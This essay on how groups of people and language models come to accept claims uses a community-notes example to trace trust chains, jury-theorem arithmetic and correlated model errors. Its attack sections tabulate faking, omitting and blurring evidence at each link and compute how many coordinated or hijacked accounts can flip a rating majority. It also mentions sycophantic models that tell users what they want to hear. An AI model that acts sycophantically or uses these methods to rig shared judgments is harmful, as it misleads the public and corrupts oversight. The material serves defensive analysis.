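# How people and language models form shared beliefs, and how to defend the process against manipulation

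## What shared knowledge is and who can corrupt it

A collective epistemic system is a group together with the rules, tools and institutions it uses to decide what to accept as true. Examples include a jury, a scientific field, an online encyclopedia and a crowd of volunteers who attach corrections to posts on a social network. Each has some form of validation, the checks a claim must pass before the group treats it as settled, such as a vote or peer review. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write, pass on and check claims in many of these systems. People who want to mislead a group can use language models to do it, or manipulate the models the group relies on.

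Philosophers were slow to study how groups come to know things. Descartes and Locke wanted each thinker to work things out alone, and the Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, took a motto that means roughly "take no one's word for it". Social epistemology, the study of how people pursue truth with the help of others or in spite of them, became an established field only in the last few decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* credits the field's main strand to Alvin Goldman, who in 1999 proposed judging social practices by how reliably they produce true beliefs. Research on influence operations, the organised and often covert campaigns by which governments and others try to sway opinion, starts from the people who mean harm and borrows ideas from computer security to study them. Farrell and Schneier (2018), in *Information Attacks on Democracies*, treated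 a democracy as an information system. The paper behind that essay, *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy*, applies to a whole country the security engineer's notions of an attack surface (the places open to attack) and a threat model (who might attack, and how). Moldoveanu and Baum (2026), in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, named a field that studies how speakers exploit the trust that holds mixed groups of people and models together.

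### Why most knowledge is second-hand

Testimony means accepting a claim because a person or system has said it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) gives the circulation of blood and the geography of the world as ordinary examples of what most people know only through others. David Hume wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony.

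Philosophers disagree about what makes such trust reasonable. Reductionists, who follow Hume, think hearers need independent grounds for believing that a speaker is reliable. Anti-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, think hearers may believe what they are told unless they have reason to doubt it, much as people believe their eyes. Reductionists object that this default makes people gullible. Anti-reductionists reply that hearers can seldom check a speaker, so requiring independent grounds would leave them knowing very little. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that most philosophers on both sides accept testimony as an important source of knowledge, and argue mainly about how and when people learn from it.

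For defending a group, the more useful part of this literature explains why trust usually works. Lying takes effort and seldom benefits the liar, liars lose their reputation, and hearers filter out plainly implausible claims. These reasons apply to a stranger giving directions in the street, but they apply less well online. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reputation and sanctions have far less force in large communities where speakers can stay anonymous. The stranger also lacks the motive of an adversary, meaning a participant or outsider who tries to make the group accept, reject or doubt something for reasons other than its truth.

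Moldoveanu and Baum describe the same bargain in terms of commitment (what a speaker must defend after asserting something) and entitlement (the grounds that give the speaker the right to assert it). A reader who accepts a claim from a newspaper relies on the reporter's entitlement, which may rest on a laboratory's certificate, which rests on a measurement. Moldoveanu and Baum audit such chains using epistemic networks, graphs that link people to claims and to what they believe about each other's beliefs. A deceiver can keep the chain's citations and certificates in place after the grounds for the claim are gone.

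### A note-writing scheme

Suppose a post on a social network claims that a city's tap water contains dangerous amounts of lead and that the water company is hiding its tests. In fact the tests are public and show lead well under the legal limit. The network lets volunteers and AI accounts write a short note that corrects a post and links to a source. Volunteers then rate the note. If enough of them find it helpful, including people who usually disagree, the network shows it to everyone under the post.

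The water post is a made-up example. The scheme is based on Community Notes on X, which the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes in much the same way. Other large platforms have adopted or tried something similar.

When the note about the water appears, the scheme has accepted a claim that most of its members have never seen. Philosophers disagree over whether such a group believes anything. Summativists hold that a group believes something when all or nearly all of its members do. Margaret Gilbert argues instead that the members need only be jointly committed to believing it as a body, and critics answer that this describes acceptance rather than belief. Acceptance is what a designer needs to protect, and someone who wants to change what the scheme accepts may need to influence only a few people. The Community Notes team reports in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer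 Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) that a note in practice needs at least about ten ratings to be displayed, although nearly a million people had written or rated a note by the end of 2024.

### Shared belief and common knowledge

A shared belief is one that most members of a group hold, whether or not it is true. Shared knowledge, which philosophers usually call mutual knowledge, is something every member knows. Neither implies that anyone knows what the others think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but think nobody else knows. Once one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

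The higher levels change what people do. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, several diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and none can see their own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped their face. Suppose there are two messy diners, Ann and Bob. Each could see the other's face, so both already knew that someone was messy, but before the announcement neither knew that the other knew it. Ann now reasons that if her own face were clean, Bob would see no other messy face, conclude that his was messy, and wipe it at the first ring. He does not, so Ann wipes her face at the second ring, and Bob, reasoning the same way, wipes his. With k messy diners, the same reasoning takes k rings.

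A note displayed under a post works rather like the cook's announcement. Each reader learns that the water tests are public and can assume that other readers have seen the note too. Someone who received the same link in a private message would learn about the tests, but not what the neighbours think.

Farrell and Schneier use the term more loosely. Their "common political knowledge" is whatever people in a society broadly agree on, such as how elections work and who won the last one. They contrast it with contested political knowledge, such as what the tax rules should be. Democracies need solid common political knowledge so that citizens can argue productively about what is contested.

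### What language models do in a group

Developers train a language model on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the output often looks just like human judgment, although the process that produces it is not judgment, and warns that users may stop evaluating claims for themselves. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) sets aside the question of inner workings. It defines an epistemic AI agent as an entity that can pursue epistemic goals, such as acquiring information or avoiding error, without sustained human input, and can shape the epistemic environment outside it through its actions. The definition does not require the machine to hold beliefs. A chatbot that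 answers one question and stops hardly meets the first condition, but a program that looks for doubtful posts, drafts corrections and withdraws the weak ones meets both.

Marchal and colleagues sort the possible roles of such agents by profession, from scientist and archivist to companion and influencer. For someone defending a group, the model's role in how the group comes to accept a claim matters more. The model can be a source, a relay, a participant or a judge, and it often fills several of these roles at once.

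A model is a source when the group takes a claim from its output without seeing any earlier speaker behind it. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote about 9% of published US news articles in whole or in part. People also get news directly from chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, which drew on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, the chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. Of those users, 35% use them to get the latest news. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news. More people use AI to find information of any kind. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) found that 24% already did so weekly, more than double the share a year before.

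A model acts as a relay when it passes on what others have said, and 34% of people who use chatbots for news ask for summaries. Whether the model is a relay or a source depends on whether the reader can still see who originally said something, and many readers don't look. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about it, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and less than half of those users (4% of all respondents) said they always or often clicked through to the original story.

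A participant submits claims or votes under the group's own rules. The AI programs that write Community Notes on X are the clearest case. The Community Writer, a program built by the Community Notes team, wrote 52% of the notes that raters approved for display between 2 and 29 June 2026. AI wrote all the approved notes on 42% of the posts that had any, and people wrote all of them on 30%. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, an outside count covering a different set of accounts, reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May. Human raters still decide which notes appear, but a recurring error in one program can now turn up in half of the notes they approve, whereas the mistakes of thousands of volunteers would have varied.

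A judge assesses claims or sources that others have put forward. Of people who use chatbots for news, 33% ask whether a news source is reliable, and on X people reply to posts by asking the chatbot Grok whether they are true. These questions also help determine which posts the AI writers in Community Notes see, so asking a judge about a post can lead a participant to write a note on it. Models also act as judges within Community Notes, where a classifier screens each new AI writer's notes before volunteers rate them. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports research in which note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch. People may be asking Grok instead of checking posts for each other, but one of the papers Indicator discusses explicitly states that it has no evidence of cause and effect.

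Philosophers disagree about whether any of this output counts as testimony. Some say it doesn't, because testimony needs a speaker who bears responsibility for it, while others would extend the theory of testimony to machines. In practice, if a chatbot gets the lead limit wrong, the reader can hold nobody responsible except the company that runs it. Community Notes partly addresses this problem by requiring a verified email address and phone number for every AI writer.

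### Error, drift and attack

A false note under the water post could be an honest mistake, such as a volunteer reading micrograms as milligrams. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (2020), a report from the Alan Turing Institute, calls people who do such damage unintentionally "blunderers", to distinguish them from adversaries. The report counts a society as epistemically secure only if it reliably averts threats to how it produces, distributes, acquires and assesses reliable information, and honest mistakes threaten these processes too.

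Drift is harder to see, because no single step has to look like a mistake. Marchal and colleagues imagine an agent that compiles a report on market sentiment and includes a fictional story from social media about a company's collapse. Other systems read the report and repeat the story, and soon it appears to have many sources, though nobody intended to deceive. The note scheme could develop a similar loop. The Community Writer's makers train it on past notes and ratings, and it wrote about half of the notes now on display. Unless they correct for this, it will learn more and more from its own output. Models built on overlapping data also tend to be wrong about the same things, so when several of them act as judges, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

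In *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness*, Porter (2024) uses the term combat epistemology for the study of how bad actors intentionally exploit weaknesses in how other people come to know things. The broader term, hostile epistemology, covers any outside force that subverts inquiry, whether or not anyone planned it. According to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*, researchers at the Turing Institute's security centre found AI-enabled information threats in at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025. This figure counts crises in which such material circulated and does not measure how many people it misled.

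The three can look identical from outside. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, cites evidence that contributors to note schemes disproportionately flag and rate content they disagree with. Such a rater may be sincere, and banning every partisan would leave the scheme without contributors. Intent still matters when choosing a defence, because an adversary studies the rules and adapts to them, whereas a volunteer who confuses units will not change tactics when the scheme adds a check on units.

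### What an attacker may want

A manipulator's obvious aim is to get a falsehood accepted. In the running example, that means getting a note that "confirms" the hidden tests displayed with the scheme's authority. Porter is concerned with this kind of success, where manipulators lead competent people to contrarian theories that contradict well-established knowledge.

An adversary may instead want the scheme to reject a truth, which can be easier because it rejects most notes anyway. According to Laprevotte, about 9% of notes on X appear in public, on average 26 hours after the post, when most misleading posts are well past their peak audience. A few hostile ratings that merely delay the correct note would therefore remove much of its effect. Laprevotte also cites simulations in which a coordinated minority of 5–20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes it targeted.

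Some attacks give people a false picture of what others think without changing their own beliefs about the water. Each resident may trust the tests but keep quiet or buy bottled water because hundreds of accounts make the whole town seem alarmed. Manufactured consensus is apparent agreement produced by coordinated accounts or agents rather than by independent judgment. One possible means of producing it is an AI swarm, a set of AI-controlled personas that persist, coordinate and adapt with little human direction. Governments have also misled people about what others think. Farrell and Schneier describe how the Tunisian state before the Arab Spring required everyone to support it in public, so citizens could not tell how many others hated it. They found out through Facebook, and when an incident sparked a protest, mass demonstrations quickly followed.

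The last aim is general distrust. An adversary with this aim does not care whether the water is safe and may post forged tests pointing both ways. *Europe's Cognitive Security* (2026) observes that current influence campaigns flood the information space and imitate legitimate media, and so attack attention and trust as well as truth. Farrell and Schneier argue that Russian campaigns against the United States had the same purpose and tried to make people dispute settled matters, such as whether an election was counted properly. They add that a country should treat such attacks by insiders as no less threatening than those by foreigners. In the note scheme, the insider might be a volunteer with years of good ratings.

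## Tracing how a claim comes to be accepted

An insider with years of good ratings can do damage because other people rely on those ratings without checking the insider's latest work. A defender can find where a group relies on someone this way by tracing an accepted claim backwards, asking at each step who passed it on and why the next person believed it. Suppose the note under the water post reads "Public tests show lead well under the legal limit". The volunteers who approved it relied on an AI writer's draft. The AI writer took the result from a newspaper story, the reporter found it on the water company's website, and the company copied it from the testing laboratory's certificate.

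The drawing should give the exact wording at each link, because claims change as people repeat them. The laboratory measured lead in particular samples on particular days, but "the city's water is safe" is a much broader claim. It also helps to record what each participant could have checked and whether they did.

### Epistemic networks

An epistemic network, or epinet, puts this information into a graph. *Knowledge, Trust, Security and Covertness In Massively Distributed Social Platforms* (Moldoveanu and Baum, 2021) uses AkP to mean "A knows P" and AbP to mean "A believes P", where A is a participant and P is a claim. A can know P only if A believes it and it is true. The symbols can be nested, so AkBkP means that A knows that B knows P. A tilde means "not".

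The notation separates two ways of not knowing something. A person who is ignorant of P knows that they don't know it, which is written ~AkP & Ak(~AkP), and will ask questions when P matters. A person who is oblivious to P doesn't realize there is anything to ask about. Moldoveanu and Baum give the example of Alan, who emails Betty and sends a blind copy to her boss, Charles. Charles knows that Betty has the message and that she does not know he has it. Betty will look for signs that Alan copied someone in if she suspects he may have, but not if the possibility never occurs to her. A rater who has never wondered whether a certificate might be forged is oblivious in the same way.

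Deceivers can be oblivious too. In an example from *Epistemic Networks* (Moldoveanu and Baum, 2021), Alice falsely states on her CV that she won an engineering contest at her college in 2018, not knowing that her interviewer's son won one there that year. A group may likewise catch a forger through a check the forger has never heard of.

*Epistemic Networks* also reports a small survey that shows why a defender should map beliefs as well as contacts. Eleven academics in one department of a business school answered true-or-false questions about a proposed doctoral programme, which were checked against a document, and predicted their colleagues' answers. Overall, well-connected people were not much better at knowing what others knew. In one group of three who interacted often, beliefs about each other's answers matched in 97% of comparisons, against 54% across the department, yet the three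 were wrong about the facts. The sample is far too small to show how often this happens, but it shows that people who talk a lot can agree closely, know that they agree, and still be wrong.

### Two kinds of trust

Anyone who relies on the laboratory needs it to be honest and also good at measuring lead. Moldoveanu and Baum define these separately.

Trust in integrity is written Ak(BkP ↔ BaP), where BaP means "B asserts P" and ↔ means "if and only if". It means A knows that B will assert P if B knows it, and only then. B therefore says nothing false and withholds nothing relevant, so A can draw conclusions from B's silence. If the laboratory hasn't reported dangerous lead levels, A can conclude that it doesn't know of any.

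Trust in competence is Ak(P∈T → BkP), where T is the set of true claims. This means A knows that if P were true, B would know it. The text describes this condition as "if and only if", but the formula goes in only one direction. The difference is harmless as long as B really has knowledge, because nobody can know something false. It matters when a defender can observe only what B believes. A gullible rater who believes every claim would pass the one-way test, because they would believe all the true ones. A practical test of competence must also check whether B rejects false claims.

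The two can fail separately. A laboratory with a faulty instrument may be honest and wrong, and recalibration fixes the problem. If a laboratory with excellent instruments finds lead and hides it, the remedy is an outside inspection. In an earlier paper, *I Think You Think I Think You're Lying*, Moldoveanu and Baum described trust as depending on what people believe about each other's beliefs, and reported evidence that these higher-order beliefs help explain when people coordinate successfully.

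### Passing trust along a chain

The raters have probably never dealt with the laboratory, but under Moldoveanu and Baum's definitions, they still trust it if they trust someone who does. Moldoveanu and Baum prove that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C. The proof for integrity goes as follows.

1. B trusts C's integrity, so B knows that C asserts any relevant claim R if and only if C knows R. Call this piece of knowledge P.
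2. A trusts B's integrity. Since B knows P, B asserts P.
3. A knows that B asserts only what B knows, and whatever B knows is true. A therefore knows P.
4. Knowing P is what trusting C's integrity means, so A trusts C's integrity.

Replacing P with "if R is true, C knows R" gives the same result for competence. Repeating the argument extends trust along a chain of any length. Moldoveanu and Baum call such a chain a trust conduit, and they define facts as information that has travelled along one and rumours as information that has not.

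The direction of the arrows matters because trust is not symmetric. A resident can trust the laboratory even if the laboratory has no reason to trust the resident. If A trusts B, reliable information flows from B to A. The paper describes a conduit as carrying this information from A to B, which would require B to trust A.

The proof holds only under demanding assumptions, and the main one is part of the meaning of "knows". If A knows that B is honest, then B is honest, so the definition rules out misplaced trust, which is the case a defender worries about. With "believes" in place of "knows", the argument can show at most that A believes C is honest, and an impostor posing as C could exploit that belief.

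The second step also assumes that B tells A that C is trustworthy. Newspapers seldom vouch for a laboratory explicitly, and reporters on deadline don't tell readers everything relevant. A must also trust B on this particular subject, and a reporter who is excellent on council meetings may be a poor judge of laboratories. Finally, the scheme treats trust as all or nothing, but real sources are reliable to some degree, and small shortfalls accumulate along a chain. Moldoveanu and Baum are more cautious when they apply the result to social platforms. They say trust may pass along a series of contacts if each contact is also a relationship of trust, and they expect very large circles of trust to tempt people to break that trust.

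For someone defending the note scheme, the proof is most useful as a list of conditions to check at every link.

### Commitments and entitlements

Epinets describe what people know, while the American philosopher Robert Brandom uses commitments and entitlements to describe what speakers owe each other. Someone who asserts a claim has to defend it, and also lets listeners use it as a premise in their own reasoning. Listeners keep track of each speaker's commitments and entitlements. If a resident challenges the water company's figures, the company should produce the certificate or withdraw the claim.

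Speakers should therefore match the strength of a claim to the evidence for it. Suppose the laboratory reports that samples from twelve taps were under the limit, and the newspaper writes that the city's water is safe. Readers may treat the broader claim as settled and build on it. As *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out, the unsupported claim then enters chains of reasoning for which nobody will ever hold the original speaker accountable. Later sources may repeat the newspaper accurately and still pass on a claim that nobody has tested.

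A public claim needs more support than the speaker's private confidence. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) argues that entitlement to make such a claim rests on records and depends on their provenance, applicability and contestability. Provenance is the record of where a claim or file came from and how it was changed. A record is applicable if it bears on the claim, as when a certificate covers the right city and year. It is contestable if people can challenge it. The paper adds that a neural network's definite output does not by itself entitle the system to assert anything. An AI writer that produces the same sentence on every run has no better grounds for it than it had on the first run.

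### How attackers exploit good evidence

In 2026, Moldoveanu and Baum proposed an adversarial social epistemology that starts from these commitments and entitlements. (The definitions of trust and the proof above come from their 2021 work.) In their account, public assertions rest on chains of testimony, inference, institutional certification and tacit trust. Speakers have reasons to distort, colour, omit or fabricate information, or to keep it strategically vague, for private, reputational, rhetorical or material gain. They succeed by exploiting the same commitments and entitlements that normally make such assertions trustworthy. The framework also includes methods for auditing the chains and redressing breaches of trust.

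Moldoveanu and Baum argue that familiar accounts of epistemic bubbles, echo chambers and the spread of misinformation do not adequately capture this. An echo chamber is usually understood as a group whose members hear mostly each other and distrust outsiders, and studies of spread follow how far and how fast a false story travels. In the water example, suppose someone submits a note saying that the city's water exceeds the lead limit, with a link to a genuine laboratory certificate for another town. A rater outside any echo chamber, well read and with friends of every political persuasion, could still approve it. The note could also be accepted before the false claim has spread widely, because it needs so few ratings.

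The certificate is persuasive because certificates are usually good evidence. Advising raters to look for one would make this attack work better, unless they were also advised to check which town it covers. The scheme can't just disregard certificates either, since honest writers need them too. A similar habit of trust helped a fabricated disease called "Bixonimania" spread. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) recounts how it passed from preprints under a non-existent researcher's name to several chatbots and then to human researchers.

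### Whether a language model can give testimony

The fourth link in the water chain is a program. If its output counts as testimony, the raters can treat it much like a statement from another volunteer. If not, a defender has to find out who, if anyone, is responsible for what the program writes.

One objection to treating a language model's output as testimony is that most accounts of testimony require a speaker who intends to communicate something. In her talk *Real and Fake Testimony*, Fricker (2023) pointed out that letters, broadcasts and even anonymous web pages still originate with human beings. She classed the output of ChatGPT and voice assistants as fake testimony.

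Another objection concerns responsibility. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, follow Brandom in treating assertion as an action, which only a moral agent can perform. They argue that if nobody can hold a machine responsible for its actions, nobody can hold it accountable for the worth of its claims either. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that a system can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and those who deal with it can sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first condition. Further training for correctness may fix that, but the model still fails the second.

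Butlin and Viebahn also consider proxy assertions, which people make by having an AI system generate the words for them. This seems to offer the note scheme a solution, because the AI writer's operator could take responsibility for every note. But *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies does not close the responsibility gap, and that responsibility seems to fit the chatbot itself best. People must then either conclude that chatbots do not really speak or broaden their idea of responsibility.

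*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that better models would not settle the matter. On its account, making a commitment means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge a speaker, impose sanctions and withdraw the speaker's entitlements. No test of ability can show that a system holds such a position, though the paper leaves open whether future institutions could give it one. A note scheme that bars AI writers whose notes raters keep rejecting does not seem to do so, because the loss falls on the operator, who may be able to register another program the next day. *Do LLMs Speak?* (Leighton, 2026) takes a view in between, arguing that models take part in linguistic practice and are sensitive to its norms, but are not responsible to them. Confusing sensitivity with responsibility could let developers and deployers escape blame for harm.

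Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes two ways a belief can be justified. Someone has reflective justification for a belief if they understand why it is true, as a mathematician does after working through a proof. A belief is merely reliably justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results, even if the believer can't explain why. Commuters who trust a bridge usually have only this second kind of justification, though an engineer could explain why the bridge is safe. Hila argues that language models reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but have no access to the reasons behind it. People who rely on the models too much may stop learning those reasons themselves, and eventually few people may be able to explain them.

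Hila's claim about what models can do is the less durable part of the argument because it concerns the systems of 2024. When a model sets out a proof that others can check, readers get the reasons, whatever happens inside the model. The distinction is still useful for tracing a claim. Most people in the water chain have only reliable justification, which is fine as long as someone can explain how the laboratory took its samples. If each link only repeats the one before, nobody can answer a challenge to the claim.

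The functional reply is that a defender can leave most of this unsettled. Marchal and colleagues hold that models' effects on people and other agents are what matter for ethics and safety. They connect this position with reliabilism, the view that a belief's justification depends on how reliably the process behind it leads to truth. On that view, a system need not understand the truth as long as it tracks it. In a similar spirit, Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes that people reason about a model as if it were a human testifier, without redefining testimony, and check whether the comparison holds for the question at hand. The comparison may fail when a model is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with its user. In epinet terms, such a model may be competent and still fail the integrity test, because what it asserts depends on what the user wants to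 hear.

The functional reply is enough for estimating how often the AI writer is right. It doesn't settle who must correct the record when the AI writer is wrong, and the critics have the better case on that question. A defender should therefore note, for every model in the chain, how accurate it is on this kind of claim and which person or company is responsible for it.

The original source deserves special attention when a model passes on a claim. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that models inherit the products of human testimony but lack the standing of a speaker. It predicts that they will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than a source's identity, provenance or exact words, or the reasons for doubting it. If so, an AI writer will reproduce the style of a water report more reliably than the name of the laboratory. A volunteer who pastes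 in a model's text unchecked can make the problem worse. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* observes that people have to treat each other's words as assertions because most of what they hear is hard to verify. The volunteer therefore gets the trust normally given to an assertion without doing the work to support it.

### Five links at 90%

Suppose each link in the water chain passes the claim on correctly 90% of the time, the links fail independently and nobody checks an earlier link. The probability that the claim is intact falls to 81% after the company, 73% after the newspaper, 66% after the AI writer and about 59% (0.9⁵) at the end of the chain. A reader who considers only the raters' record would expect 90%. To reach that figure, every link would have to be almost 98% reliable. Shortening the chain also helps. If the AI writer reads the laboratory's certificate directly,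 three links remain and the probability rises to 73%.

A claim that gets changed along the way can still arrive true. If the only possible mistake is to swap "under the limit" and "over the limit", a second mistake can undo the first, and the right answer arrives about 66% of the time. The share of claims that arrive intact also depends on whether the links fail independently. With correlated error, where several judges tend to be wrong about the same things, all five links might fail on the same tenth of claims, and 90% would arrive intact. If no two links ever failed on the same claim, only 50% would.

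These figures describe accidental errors. An attacker chooses which link to corrupt and for which claim, and if nobody checks, one corrupted link is enough even when the other four are perfect. The table gives examples of what an attacker could fake, omit or leave vague at each link.

| Link | Fake | Omit | Leave vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | A measurement or a whole certificate | Samples with high readings | Where and when staff took the samples |
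| Water company | A page that imitates the company's website | Districts with poor results | Whether a figure is an average or a maximum |
| Newspaper | A quotation or an entire news site | The legal limit, so that any amount of lead sounds alarming | Which laboratory did the tests |
| AI writer | A source the program relies on | The date or scope of the certificate | Whether "tests" means three samples or three hundred |
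| Raters | Accounts that pose as independent volunteers | Ratings that a correct note needs | Why they found a note unhelpful |

Someone can expose a forged laboratory certificate by asking the laboratory whether it issued the document. Omission and vagueness are harder to catch because every sentence may be true. "Tests found lead in the city's water" is accurate even if the amount was tiny, but readers may conclude that the water is unsafe. A complete record of where the sentence came from would not correct that impression.

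Some readers skip the chain and look at how many others seem convinced. In *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) studied discussions of AI agents on Reddit and warn that readers may take upvotes as a proxy for credibility and evaluate claims less critically. If a group displays votes before anyone has checked a claim, the drawing should include the display as a separate link.

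### A checklist of points of attack

With the chain on paper, a defender can go through it with these questions.

- Identities: Who stands behind each account, organisation and AI writer? Could one actor pose as many participants (a Sybil attack), or take over an account that others already trust?
- Arguments: Does each claim follow from the one before it, and is it any stronger? At which link did a qualification disappear?
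- Sources: Can a reader reach the original record, confirm its provenance and see that it concerns this claim? Do several citations lead back to the same document?
- Combining rules: How many approvals turn a claim into an accepted one, and who can give them? Could a small group reach that number, block it, or delay the result until it no longer matters?
- Trust itself: Does each participant rely on the previous one's integrity, competence or both, and on what evidence? Who would notice if a trusted participant began to behave differently, and who would have to answer for a false claim?

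## Estimating how accurate the group is and how few attackers can mislead it

Tracing a claim shows where a group can go wrong, but not how often it does. Someone defending the note scheme also needs to estimate how often the raters reach the right verdict when nobody interferes, and how many dishonest raters it would take to change that verdict. Both estimates are easy to calculate if raters judge independently. But real raters read the same news and see each other's votes, and language models trained on similar text make similar mistakes, so estimates that assume independence are usually too optimistic.

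### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose an odd number n of people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability p whatever the others do. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n+1)/2 to n,

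where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right.

If each rater can tell an accurate note from an inaccurate one 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 raters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98%. The larger group is more accurate because its share of correct votes stays closer to 60% and so rarely falls below half. For the same reason, if each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

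*Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that the theorem assumes voters are equally competent and better than chance, no shared influence affects their votes, and each picks exactly one of two options. The note scheme meets none of these assumptions. Raters differ in skill, choose which notes to rate, and often get their facts from the same few sources.

The margin of a vote also affects how likely the majority is to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives this probability as 1/(1+(q/p)ᵈ), where p is each adviser's chance of being right, q is 1−p, and d is the margin in votes. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time reach the right answer 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8–6. The formula doesn't include the total number of votes, so a 501–499 vote is no better evidence than 8–6.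 A narrow margin is also easy to fake. If two of the eight accounts in an 8–6 majority turn out to belong to one operator, removing them leaves a tie.

### How many false votes it takes

Suppose an attacker adds 20 accounts to the 101 honest raters, and all 20 vote for the falsehood. A correct verdict now needs 61 of the 121 votes. The honest raters cast 60.6 correct votes on average, so the majority is right only about half the time.

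| False votes added to 101 honest ones | Votes in a majority | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 98% |
| 10 | 56 | 85% |
| 20 | 61 | 51% |
| 30 | 66 | 16% |

If n honest raters are each correct with probability p, correct votes outnumber honest mistakes by n(2p−1) on average. An attacker who adds about that many coordinated false votes makes the wrong result about as likely as the right one. At 60% accuracy, the attacker needs a fifth as many accounts as there are honest raters, and at 55% only a tenth. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% doubles the number of accounts the attacker needs, as does doubling the number of honest raters.

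An attacker needs fewer accounts if they take over existing ones instead of adding new ones, because each takeover removes an honest vote as well as adding a false one. In the group of 101, about 17 takeovers are enough. Small panels are much easier to mislead. With 11 honest raters, two false votes cut the majority's accuracy from 75% to 53%, which is worrying for a scheme that can display a note after about ten ratings. These figures assume a simple majority vote and would change with medians, trimming or bridging.

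### Why a hundred judges may count as three

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three automatic classifiers that sort the speakers at city council meetings. Separately they were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The three often made the same mistakes, so the vote was only one percentage point more accurate than the best classifier.

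The correlation between two judges' errors, written ρ, measures this overlap. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes are unrelated to the other's, and 1 if they always err together. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. When every pair of judges has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is (σ²/n)(1+(n−1)ρ). The same variance would come from a smaller number of independent judges, namely

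effective voices = n/(1+(n−1)ρ).

At ρ = 0.3, a hundred judges count as about three independent judges, and so do a thousand, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ. The first ten already count as 2.7, so the other 990 add only about 0.6.

Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time have a majority that is right 65% of the time, whereas the jury theorem predicts 98% for 101 such judges. The 65% is only a rough guide to how a correlated group performs, because ρ measures the correlation between pairs of judges and a majority depends on how the whole group behaves. Suppose 101 judges are each right 60% of the time, with ρ = 0.3. If they all copy one colleague on a random 30% of claims and judge the rest independently, their majority is right about 87% of the time. Accuracy and correlation are the same if everyone gets the easiest 31% of claims right and each judge independently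 has a 42% chance of being right on each of the others. But the majority is then right only about 35% of the time. An attacker who can tell which claims are hard for this group can mislead it without any false accounts.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Designers often put several models on a panel in the hope that their mistakes will differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.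 A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converted such overlaps into effective voices. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel counted as 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. A simulated panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates scored about 94%. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time.

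Weighting the votes more cleverly hardly helped, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Some items are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most people is not always mistaken. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people counted as four to six, assuming the annotators are interchangeable.

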